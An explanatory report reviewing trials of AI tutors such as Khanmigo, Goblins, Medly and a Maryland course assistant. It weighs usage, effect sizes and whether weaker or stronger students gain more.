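Students in the chosen grades gained 0.06 SD more per school year than students in the other grades. The gain was 0.02 SD in the first year, when they practiced for about 6 hours, and 0.08 SD in the second, when they practiced for about 11. The 0.06 SD gain is only marginally significant, and the difference between the two years could be due to chance. Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor produces gains of about this size.

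These figures include students who had left the sessions because their scores improved. By the last term, 40% of the sample had left. Dropping these students would have biased the comparison, because the students the program helped most were the most likely to leave. Oreopoulos and Low kept everyone in the analysis and estimated the effect of a full year in the sessions. In the second year, students in the chosen grades were in the sessions for about 61% of their time in the study, so a gain of 0.084 SD across all of them implies about 0.14 SD for a student who stayed all year. This assumes that students kept none of the benefit after leaving. If they kept some, 0.14 SD is too high.

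### What students typed

For 563 students in the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched every message to Khanmigo with the exercise the student was doing at the time. They divided practice into exercise sessions, each running from the start of one exercise to the start of the next.

Of these students, 96% messaged Khanmigo at least once. The median student messaged it on a third of the days they practiced, in 14% of all exercise sessions, and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Students were therefore only slightly more likely to message the tutor when they made a mistake.

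A tenth of the students messaged Khanmigo in at least half of the sessions in which they made a mistake, while a quarter did so in 8% or fewer. Oreopoulos and Low don't report whether the heavy users started with higher scores.

The messages themselves were mostly short.

| Type of message | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to Khanmigo's question, such as a number | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
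| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

This works out to about 24 messages per student containing a question or some reasoning over the year, or roughly one for every two days of practice. The bare answers are harder to interpret, because a student who types only a number may be making minimal effort or may just be responding to a tutor that keeps asking questions.

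In one of the conversations the paper paraphrases, a student typed 48 and explained that it was 6 times 8. Khanmigo replied that this was the area of a rectangle and asked what to do next for a triangle. The student answered "2 rectangles", and when Khanmigo asked for their side lengths, "10, 6". Khanmigo suggested looking at the first rectangle again, and the student typed "2, 10". The student was clearly working on the problem, but these replies gave the tutor little information to work with.

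When Khanmigo asked another student about the hour hands on some clocks, the student typed "idk" and then asked for the answer. A third wanted the answer because they had already gotten the problem wrong and saw no point in doing it again. That complaint was reasonable, because the platform had recorded the mistake and working through the problem would not change the score.

Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, writes that many students tried to get answers from Khanmigo and largely stopped using it when it withheld them. The weekly counts only partly support this. From the fall to the spring of the second year, students still in the sessions continued to have about 2.6 conversations a week with Khanmigo, while their weekly practice rose from 42 to 48 minutes, so they used it less per minute of practice but didn't stop using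 it.

Students also had help besides Khanmigo. There was a teacher in the room for every four to eight students. Khan Academy's exercises also offer step-by-step hints and worked examples (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026, *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*). A student who ignored Khanmigo after a mistake may have read a hint or asked the teacher instead, so the 17% may understate how often students sought help. An AI tutor may be more useful to a student practicing alone.

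### Low use in other programs

Younger students made even less use of an AI reading tutor. Carly Robinson and her colleagues studied it in two high-poverty districts, one of which used it in an after-school program. Students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. Oreopoulos and Low add that assigning human tutors to encourage the students raised use but not achievement. In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), Robinson said the study doesn't show that AI tutoring fails: "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

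A program called Goblins did better, by a modest standard. Its AI tutor can talk through a cartoon avatar of the student's own teacher, draw on a virtual whiteboard, and speak Spanish and six other languages. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that about 6,000 middle school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it in 2025–26, and half of them solved at least two problems a week. Those students scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end math test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Only 6% used it for half an hour a week.

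Jing Liu, who led the study, suspects that students liked talking to a version of their teacher. But teachers chose and assigned the problems, which gave students a reason to log on whether or not the tutor appealed to them. The number of problems solved also doesn't show how many students talked with the tutor about them. Since the study wasn't randomized, the 0.11 SD could reflect the motivation of the students who did the work.

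### What the trial leaves open

The trial can't separate Khanmigo's effect from Khan Academy's because no group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo. The plan in the AEA RCT Registry's *AI-Powered Tutoring* was to give Khanmigo to every student in the chosen grades, for the best chance of detecting the effect of the full program.

Oreopoulos and Low looked for indirect evidence by comparing students within the chosen grades. Each additional skill a student brought to proficiency per week was associated with end-of-term scores 0.015 SD higher. Each additional weekly conversation with Khanmigo was associated with scores 0.006 SD higher, but this difference fell to about zero when they compared students who had mastered the same number of skills.

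This comparison is slightly biased against the tutor, because comparing students who mastered equal numbers of skills removes any benefit from conversations that helped them master those skills. Students who need more help may also start more conversations, which would make the tutor look less effective than it is. The low use is stronger evidence, because a tutor that the median student ignored in most sessions is unlikely to have produced much of the gain.

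Only students below grade level took part, so the trial also can't compare them with high achievers. Their average gain was 0.04 SD per term, and each additional SD of starting score was associated with an extra gain of 0.013 SD per term, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.09. That range is wide enough that higher scorers could have gained twice the average while students 1 SD below them gained nothing.

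Another limitation is that the gains were measured on the MAP test, which Khan Academy also uses to choose students' exercises, so practice on the platform may match the test unusually well. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add results from Tennessee's state test, which isn't used to choose exercises.

### How Khan Academy responded

Khan conceded in April 2026, before the trial's results came out, that students made little use of Khanmigo and that for many of them it was "a non-event". He compared it to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to come over, which most won't do. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that only around 15% of students with access engage with Khanmigo. The 96% in Tennessee is higher partly because it counts anyone who ever sent a message and because those students practiced in scheduled sessions.

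When the results appeared, Khan argued in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that 0.14 SD is the figure that matters most. He correctly notes that most control schools were using other software, so the trial measures what Khan Academy adds to those programs, not its full benefit over having none. But the 0.14 is the 0.084 scaled up, and it rests on the same evidence. Khan is wrong that the researchers got it by isolating students who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year. They deliberately avoided doing so because the program had helped those students least. A district deciding whether to buy the program should expect something closer to 0.06 to 0.08 SD, since its students will also leave remedial sessions when they improve.

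Khan attributes the low use to students' reluctance to seek help and to a design that waited for them to ask. Khan Academy decided in January 2025 to rebuild the platform, after seeing that students who had to open a separate chat often kept guessing or stopped practicing instead. It piloted the new version with about 5,100 students in five districts in 2025–26, according to its *Built in the Open*, and planned to give it to all its partner districts in the summer of 2026.

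In the new version, Khanmigo is part of the exercise. If a student asks for help before trying a problem, it gives little more than a hint and some encouragement. After a wrong answer, it opens automatically and offers to go through the problem. Khan Academy has also relaxed its rule against giving answers, so Khanmigo can explain a solution more directly after the student has tried the problem. Khan Academy's account of the pilot quotes enthusiastic students and school staff but gives no figures for how often students used the tutor or how much they learned.

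### Is opening the tutor automatically enough?

On January 29, 2026, during the second year of the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy changed the version those students were using so that the chat window opened by itself soon after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how much students used Khanmigo afterward. Students messaged it in about the same share of exercise sessions, including sessions in which they made a mistake, and sent about as many messages when they used it.

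The Tennessee result suggests that having to click to open the tutor was not the main obstacle. The redesign may still work, because it responds to a particular mistake, when the student may want to know what went wrong. The window in Tennessee opened before the student had done anything, when most students had no question yet.

A companion experiment in the same district gives some evidence that stepping in after mistakes helps students. Oreopoulos and colleagues built a practice platform, NUMI, and randomly gave an AI tutor to some of more than 6,000 middle school students. Chalkbeat reports that the tutor popped up without prompting. Students with the tutor were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake, but they worked more slowly and finished about one fewer question in the first exercise.

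A week later, all the students took a short test without AI. Among those who had been required to get three answers in a row right before moving on, students with the tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on the material from their first exercise than students without it. The difference was marginally significant, but it was about as large as the effect of the practice itself. The experiment lasted a single class period, so we can't tell from it whether students would keep responding to the tutor over a year.

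Khan also told Barshay that he plans to count a problem toward students' correct answers if they get it wrong and then redo it with Khanmigo's help. This would give the student who saw no point in redoing a problem a reason to do it. But it could also let weak students pass more skills without learning them.

### Khan Academy's own tests of the tutor

Between October 2025 and April 2026, Khan Academy ran about 20 tests of changes to its AI tutor, Khanmigo, covering more than 15 million conversations. The main measure of learning was whether a student who had just used the tutor correctly solved the next problem on the same skill without help (next-item correctness).

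Giving Khanmigo a summary of the student's recent right and wrong answers raised next-item correctness by 3.4%. Having it offer a short review of prerequisite skills the student hadn't mastered raised correctness by 2.7%, and this change should matter most for students who are far behind. Adding examples of different types of problems to Khanmigo's instructions had no effect. Khan Academy reports an overall improvement of six percentage points, which seems to be the sum of the two results, though gains from separate tests don't necessarily add up.

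These tests compare one version of Khanmigo with another, so they can't show whether students learn more from it than from a written hint. They also include only students who chose to use it and then tried another problem. Developers can use the tests to improve the tutor for the minority of students who talk to it, but low use was the larger problem in Tennessee.

One test also shows that message counts can be a poor measure of engagement. Khanmigo relies on a second program that checks the math in each conversation. When Udeshi and colleagues cut back the guidance this program gave the tutor, Khanmigo gave away the final answer before students had tried the problem 85.5% less often. Conversations became about 8% longer, but their measure of whether students were thinking actively fell by 18%. Udeshi and colleagues believe that students who no longer got the answer kept asking for it. If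 students send more messages to the redesigned tutor, part of the increase could also come from repeated requests for the answer.

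## Who has gained most in trials of AI tutors?

Neither strong nor weak students have consistently gained more in trials of AI tutors. Beginners gained most in a programming course in Taipei, and students with higher starting scores gained most in an English program in Nigeria. In a trial of science revision in England, disadvantaged pupils and their classmates gained about the same. Few studies make such comparisons, and some of them divide students by family background instead of prior achievement. Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

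Most of these programs required or scheduled the practice, so they are better evidence of what students learn from an AI tutor than of who would choose to use one.

### Scores with the AI and learning without it

An AI tutor can raise students' scores while they use it without making them better at the same work on their own. The best-known example is a trial by Bastani and colleagues at a large high school in Turkey, published in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. According to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a later attempt to simulate the experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 50 classrooms in grades 9 to 11, with nearly 1,000 students, to one of three groups. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a math topic and students then practiced it. Some classrooms practiced with GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, some with a guarded version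 that gave hints and withheld solutions, and some with only textbooks and notes. Students then took an exam without AI.

According to the summary in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), unrestricted GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48%, but its users scored 17% lower on the exam than students who had practiced without AI. The guarded version raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well on the exam as the students without AI. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that students may have stopped trying once they realized that the guarded version wouldn't give them the answers. Practice scores alone would have wrongly suggested that the students without AI had learned the least.

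These averages don't show whether weak or strong students lost more. The trial also excluded honors classes, because the school doesn't assign students to them at random, so it provides little evidence about the strongest students.

A smaller trial in five UK schools found a milder version of the same pattern. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the math platform Eedi, describes the trial of 165 students aged 13 to 15. Students who got a question wrong received either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a Google model, with a person approving each of its messages. When students tried the same question again, 65% of those with a hint and 93% of those with LearnLM got it right. On the first question of the next topic, the figures were 56% and 66%. The AI tutor's advantage over the hint fell from 28 percentage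 points to 10 on the new topic, and the 10 points are the better measure of what students learned.

### Why studies of workers don't settle the question

Studies of people using AI at work have found the largest gains among novices, which suggests that AI might also help weak students most. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI system that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices improved by about a third, while the most experienced agents hardly improved.

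But this mainly measures what people produce while the AI is helping them. Suppose an AI system can write an essay worth 70 points out of 100. A weak student who would have scored 50 hands in the AI's essay and gains 20 points, while a strong student who would have scored 70 gains nothing. The gap disappears, but it will be 20 points again at the next closed-book exam unless the weak student learned something from the AI's essay.

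Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found some evidence that the agents learned, since those who had been using the system kept some of their gains when it went down. However, these agents handled similar calls all day and saw how customers responded to each suggestion, so they had many chances to learn what worked. By contrast, Fan cites an experiment in which professional software engineers learned a new programming library. Those who had AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz afterward and finished the work no faster.

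Perhaps the closest link between the two kinds of evidence is a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which Oreopoulos and colleagues describe. The AI gave human tutors suggestions during online sessions, and their students were more likely to master math topics. The gains were largest for students whose tutors had started with low ratings. The AI helped the weakest workers most and also improved learning, but the trial compared weak and strong tutors rather than weak and strong students.

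### Beginners in Taipei

A five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools gives the most detailed comparison by prior skill. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the course, which combined lectures with practice problems and a chatbot that avoided giving answers until a student had made a real effort. Two of the researchers, Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, had also worked on the Turkish trial.

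A lottery divided the students into two groups with the same lectures and the same chatbot. One group worked through the problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other group, an algorithm picked the difficulty of each problem by estimating how well the student understood the topic from their attempts at earlier problems and their conversations with the chatbot. Older adaptive software usually has only right and wrong answers, which are not much use in programming because small punctuation errors make most first attempts fail even if the student has the right idea.

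On an in-person final exam without digital devices, the students with the algorithm scored 0.15 SD higher. The difference was 0.215 SD among beginners and 0.008 SD among students who had rated their own Python skills as intermediate or better. Taipei's high schools select students by entrance exam, and the gain was also larger in the less selective schools (0.173 SD) than in the more selective ones (0.039 SD).

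The evidence that the groups differed is weaker than it appears from these numbers. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.09 SD for the beginners' gain and 0.11 SD for the experienced students' gain. The difference between the two gains therefore has a standard error of about 0.14 SD. If the true gains were equal, a difference as large as the observed 0.21 SD would arise by chance about one time in eight. The difference between the two types of school, 0.13 SD, is smaller than its standard error. The analysis also leaves out more than a quarter of the 1,047 students who took part, including those who dropped out.

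The trial suggests that beginners may gain more than other students from well-chosen problems. Similarly, de Barros and Ganimian found that setting work at each student's level in Rajasthan's model schools helped mainly the lowest-scoring quarter. Because both groups in the trial had the chatbot, it doesn't show whether beginners also gain more from talking to an AI tutor.

Students with the algorithm spent more time on the platform and made more attempts, but they did not solve more problems. Chung and colleagues estimate that this extra effort accounts for nearly all of the gain, although they caution that other differences between students could have affected both effort and scores. These students also asked the chatbot for explanations more often and for answers less often, even though both groups used the same chatbot. Students may have less reason to ask for the answer when a problem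 is the right difficulty for them.

### Stronger students in Nigeria

In a Nigerian trial of AI tutoring, students at every starting level gained, but girls and students with higher initial scores gained the most. De Simone and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested a World Bank program in which first-year senior secondary students practiced English after school for six weeks. The students used Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4 at the time, with teachers guiding them. On a written test at the end, they scored 0.31 SD higher than the comparison group across English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.23 SD higher in English alone.

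The comparison group had no extra sessions, so some of the gain may come from the additional hours of English with a teacher. A chatbot that teaches English by writing in English may also be more useful to students who already read English fairly well. If so, the pattern might not carry over to math.

The trials in Nigeria and Taipei compared different things, so their results don't conflict. The Nigerian trial measured the effect of having an AI tutor and supervised sessions against having neither, and the Taipei trial measured the effect of better-chosen problems for students who already had an AI tutor.

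### Knowledge and self-regulation

Whether a weak student gains from an AI tutor may depend on why the student is weak. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* summarizes a trial in which students could use an AI tutor while reading. Students with unrestricted access learned more than those with restricted access. They gradually worked the tutor into their reading, sending shorter and more frequent questions, while the restricted group sent a burst of questions as soon as they could. The gains were concentrated among students who knew little about the subject beforehand and among those with strong self-regulation, who procrastinated less and were less easily distracted.

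In an ordinary class, students who know little about a subject are often also the ones who put off studying it, and these two traits often have opposite effects on how much they gain. A diligent low achiever could gain a lot, while one who struggles to get started could gain almost nothing. The beginners in Taipei were new to Python but not necessarily weak students, and they were probably closer to the diligent group, since they had joined a program that awarded a government-endorsed certificate they could use in college applications.

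How students use the AI matters too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI. They all then took a test without AI, and another a week later. Fan reports that access to AI raised scores on the first test by 0.27 SD among the 211 participants, and that most of the gain lasted the week. The gain lasted for students who had used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had let it write for them. But the students chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been more interested in the topic.

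### Family background in England

The English trial compared students by family income. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, tested Medly, an AI tutor for the science exams that English students take at 16. Medly gives students practice questions, marks their written answers and adjusts the difficulty. For four weeks, students aged 13 to 15 were supposed to spend about half an hour a week either using Medly or, in the comparison group, revising the same topic in any other way they liked. Some of the comparison students used other software. The Medly students scored 0.33 SD higher on a short test of exam-style questions.

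In the trial of Medly, students from low-income families gained 0.28 SD and the others gained 0.35 SD, a difference far too small for a trial of this size to detect. Given the published margin of error, the true difference could be about 0.3 SD in either direction, nearly as large as the average gain. So the trial can't rule out that Medly did almost nothing for disadvantaged students, or that it helped them much more than the others.

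Another reason for caution is that 31% of the 929 students who took the first test didn't take the last one, and more of the missing students came from the comparison group. The test also used the kind of question that Medly is designed to train students to answer. An AI system marked the answers, though teachers checked the marks and could change them.

### Studies without random assignment

Stronger students seemed to get more out of intensive practice at Shantou University Medical College in China. The college offered a virtual patient powered by DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. Students interviewed it by text or voice to practice taking a medical history, then received a report on what they had missed. *Real-World Impact and Educational Effectiveness of an AI-Powered Medical History-Taking System* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 157 students who chose to use it in the month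 before their practical exam with 157 similar students who didn't. In the exam, where students interviewed a person trained to play a patient, users scored 2.1 points higher out of 70.

Among the users, those who practiced intensively scored 1.6 points higher than the rest, which could be due to chance. But the benefit of intensive practice appeared to depend on students' earlier grades. Stronger students who practiced a lot were more likely to get an "excellent" mark (p = 0.04), and scores followed a similar but weaker pattern (p = 0.07). The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and each group had only about 80 students. An "excellent" mark also required 85% of the points, so a few extra points could be enough to earn a strong student that mark but not a weaker one.

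The virtual patient is more a practice tool than a tutor, and students have to decide for themselves how to use its feedback. If the pattern is real, it may be because stronger students are better at using a list of missed questions to improve their interviews.

Lee (2026) reports in *Who Benefits, and When?* that stronger students gained early and weaker ones later, but the study is too small to support much. It followed 23 third graders in one class for a semester, with no comparison class. Weaker children often take longer to learn new material, so the same pattern could appear without any software. The platform, Tok-Tok Math Expedition, is adaptive software with games and automated feedback, and Lee doesn't describe an AI tutor that converses with students.

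If larger studies found the same timing, a four-week trial like the English one might miss part of what weak students eventually gain, as with ALEKS in the Dominican Republic.

*Verified, not generated* (2026) describes a university course in which AI helped mainly the weakest students, though it wrote study materials rather than tutoring them. Google's NotebookLM wrote the materials for half of the course, and a human tutor checked them before release. Marks held steady in that half and fell in the other. The share of marks below an upper second, Britain's second-highest degree class, was 24.7 percentage points lower than the researchers would otherwise have expected. The middle and top of the distribution didn't change. The researchers conclude that AI widens gaps when students have to judge its output themselves and narrows them when someone accountable has already done so. One course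 is thin evidence for such a general rule, but the idea is plausible, since students who don't know a subject will struggle to spot mistakes in it.

| Study | AI system | Length | Final test | Weaker or disadvantaged students | Other students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python course, Taipei | Same chatbot for everyone, with an algorithm choosing problems for half | 5 months | In person, no devices | +0.215 SD (beginners) | +0.008 SD |
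| After-school English, Nigeria | GPT-4 through Microsoft Copilot | 6 weeks | Written | Gained | Gained more |
| Medly, England | Several language models | 4 weeks | Five exam-style questions | +0.28 SD (low-income) | +0.35 SD |
| Virtual patient, China (not randomized) | DeepSeek | 1 month | Interview with a person playing a patient | Little extra from intensive practice | More from intensive practice |
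| Study assistant, University of Maryland | GPT-4o | 1 semester | Final course grades | Loss more than twice as large (first-generation students) | Smaller loss |

### The Maryland trial

The last study in the table is the most negative and the most disputed. Before offering its AI study assistant to all 40,000 students, the University of Maryland asked researchers to test it. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and answered questions using materials instructors selected from the course website. In the fall of 2025, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned half of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). The sample included 2,379 undergraduates in subjects ranging from English to biology.

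Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had the assistant, enough to move a median student down to about the 36th percentile. Across all the courses, including those the researchers could only pair with a similar course, grades were 0.29 SD lower, a difference that was only marginally significant. Homework scores didn't improve either. In the same-course comparison, students with the assistant were active on the course website on fewer days, and their recorded participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions was 0.90 SD lower.

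The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents didn't go to college, as for other students. Liu and colleagues found little other evidence that the effects differed between groups.

Students with lower high school grades were generally more likely to use the assistant than those with higher grades, though not all of the differences were statistically significant. The reverse is usually true of voluntary help, such as the on-demand tutoring that students with failing grades seldom tried. Of students' requests, 74% were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% involved practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

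### Can a tool that few students use lower everyone's grades?

Only about 15% of the students who had access to the assistant ever used it, and about 40% of those used it for just one session. Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026) that such a large effect is therefore hard to believe. Bartanen adds that most of the use came from one or two science and math courses, and that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutor mode, which guides students toward an answer. The rest left it in the default mode, which gives answers directly, so Bartanen thinks the trial hardly tested AI tutoring.

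Arithmetic supports the objection. If the assistant affected only the 15% of students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD to lower the class average by 0.37 SD. That would take a median student to the bottom 1% of the class. Their participation would have had to fall by 6 SD to lower average participation by 0.90 SD, which is impossible in practice.

So either the assistant also affected students who never used it, or something else caused most of the difference. The blogger L O L G O P (2026) reports in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* that grades fell even among students who never used the assistant, and suggests that its presence made AI seem more acceptable in the course. Students also had access to other AI tools, so this could have led them to use ChatGPT more for their coursework.

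Chance differences between instructors are another possible explanation. Each group had 15 instructors, so a few strict graders in one group could noticeably shift its average grades. Participation is even more sensitive to these differences because it depends on how many online quizzes and discussions each instructor sets. The same-course comparison removes differences between subjects but relies on fewer instructors.

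If most of the difference didn't come from students using the assistant, we also can't attribute the larger loss among first-generation students to an AI tutor. Allowing AI in a course might still make students less engaged and hurt those with the least support at home most, which would be a concern, but the trial's results could also be due to chance. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) quotes Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the trial's paper: "We don't have clear findings from the study." The university has not yet released the assistant more widely.

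### Two studies with better results

Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also led the study of Goblins, the Arizona math tutor, in which regular use was associated with a gain of 0.11 SD. The school district encouraged teachers to use Goblins with struggling students, though some assigned it to whole classes and others didn't use it. It seemed to reach some students who are often hard to engage, including those learning English and those with disabilities. That may get more of them to practice, but it doesn't show whether they learned more per problem than their classmates.

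A larger university trial, published in November 2026, found the opposite of the Maryland result. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues invited 42 instructors to design their own AI tools for courses in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The tools included tutors for exam practice, and simulated clients and other characters for students to interview. A lottery decided which classes started right away and which waited a term. Classes with the AI tools scored 0.32 SD higher on supervised exams taken without AI (plausible range 0.06 to 0.59).

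This design handles differences between instructors better than Maryland's. Li and colleagues compared raw exam scores in each class with those in earlier classes that the same instructor had taught in the same course, so strict graders aren't compared with lenient ones. They dropped ten class-terms in which students could have used AI in the exams, under a rule they added after the trial had started. The gain also includes any benefit from instructors rethinking their courses, which might have helped students even without AI.

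Li and colleagues report an average gain of 0.32 SD but don't have enough data to tell which tools worked best. One instructor said that "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once". If the heavy users were mostly high-achieving students, the gap between them and low-achieving students could still have widened.

Li and colleagues attribute their result to the instructors' knowledge of their own classes. Most of the instructors also required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer, which few Maryland students had to do. That difference could explain part of the contrast.

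### Would a stronger model narrow the gap?

Nearly all of these results come from models that newer ones have far surpassed. Students in Turkey and Nigeria used GPT-4. The Maryland assistant ran on GPT-4o, which also drafted the practice problems in Taipei. Google has built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its Gemini models, and the trial report advises anyone repeating the study to use a newer model. Harrison and colleagues call an AI tutor a "moving intervention" because the software may have changed by the time anyone publishes a trial of it.

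A stronger model would make fewer mistakes and explain better. This should help weak students most if, as *Verified, not generated* argues, the burden of judging AI output falls hardest on them. But accuracy was already good in the LearnLM trial. The model drafted 3,617 messages, and when the supervising tutors later reviewed the ones they had edited or rewritten, they found five factual errors. Tutors edited messages most often for pace, because the model kept asking probing questions after students had lost patience.

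Better models may also be easier to misuse. Fan cites a study of 3.2 million interactions on an adaptive learning platform, which found that students spent less time on the kinds of problems ChatGPT could solve after its release. Their later scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. As models improve, they can solve more of what teachers assign, which leaves fewer problems that students have to work through alone. A stronger model would probably have raised practice scores further in the unrestricted group in Turkey, but that result doesn't suggest that exam scores would also have risen.

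Withholding answers can hurt weak students too. In a semester-long trial with 329 students that Fan describes, students who were told specifically how to improve their work were about three times as likely to revise it as those who were only prompted to reflect. Feedback that combined the two worked best. A tutor that only asks questions may therefore not help students who don't know how to answer them.

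A stronger model could address the causes of the gap more directly if it acted before students asked for help. In the Tennessee experiment with the NUMI platform, the AI tutor stepped in after mistakes, and it helped students recover more when they had to get three answers in a row right. Under that rule, a student who copies an answer still has to solve the next problem. In Taipei, the AI helped choose the next problem, and beginners gained most. A better model could do both more precisely by using a student's work to identify which earlier skill is missing. But the Taipei students had signed up for a certificate, and it is harder to predict how a struggling seventh grader would respond to well-chosen problems in a required class.
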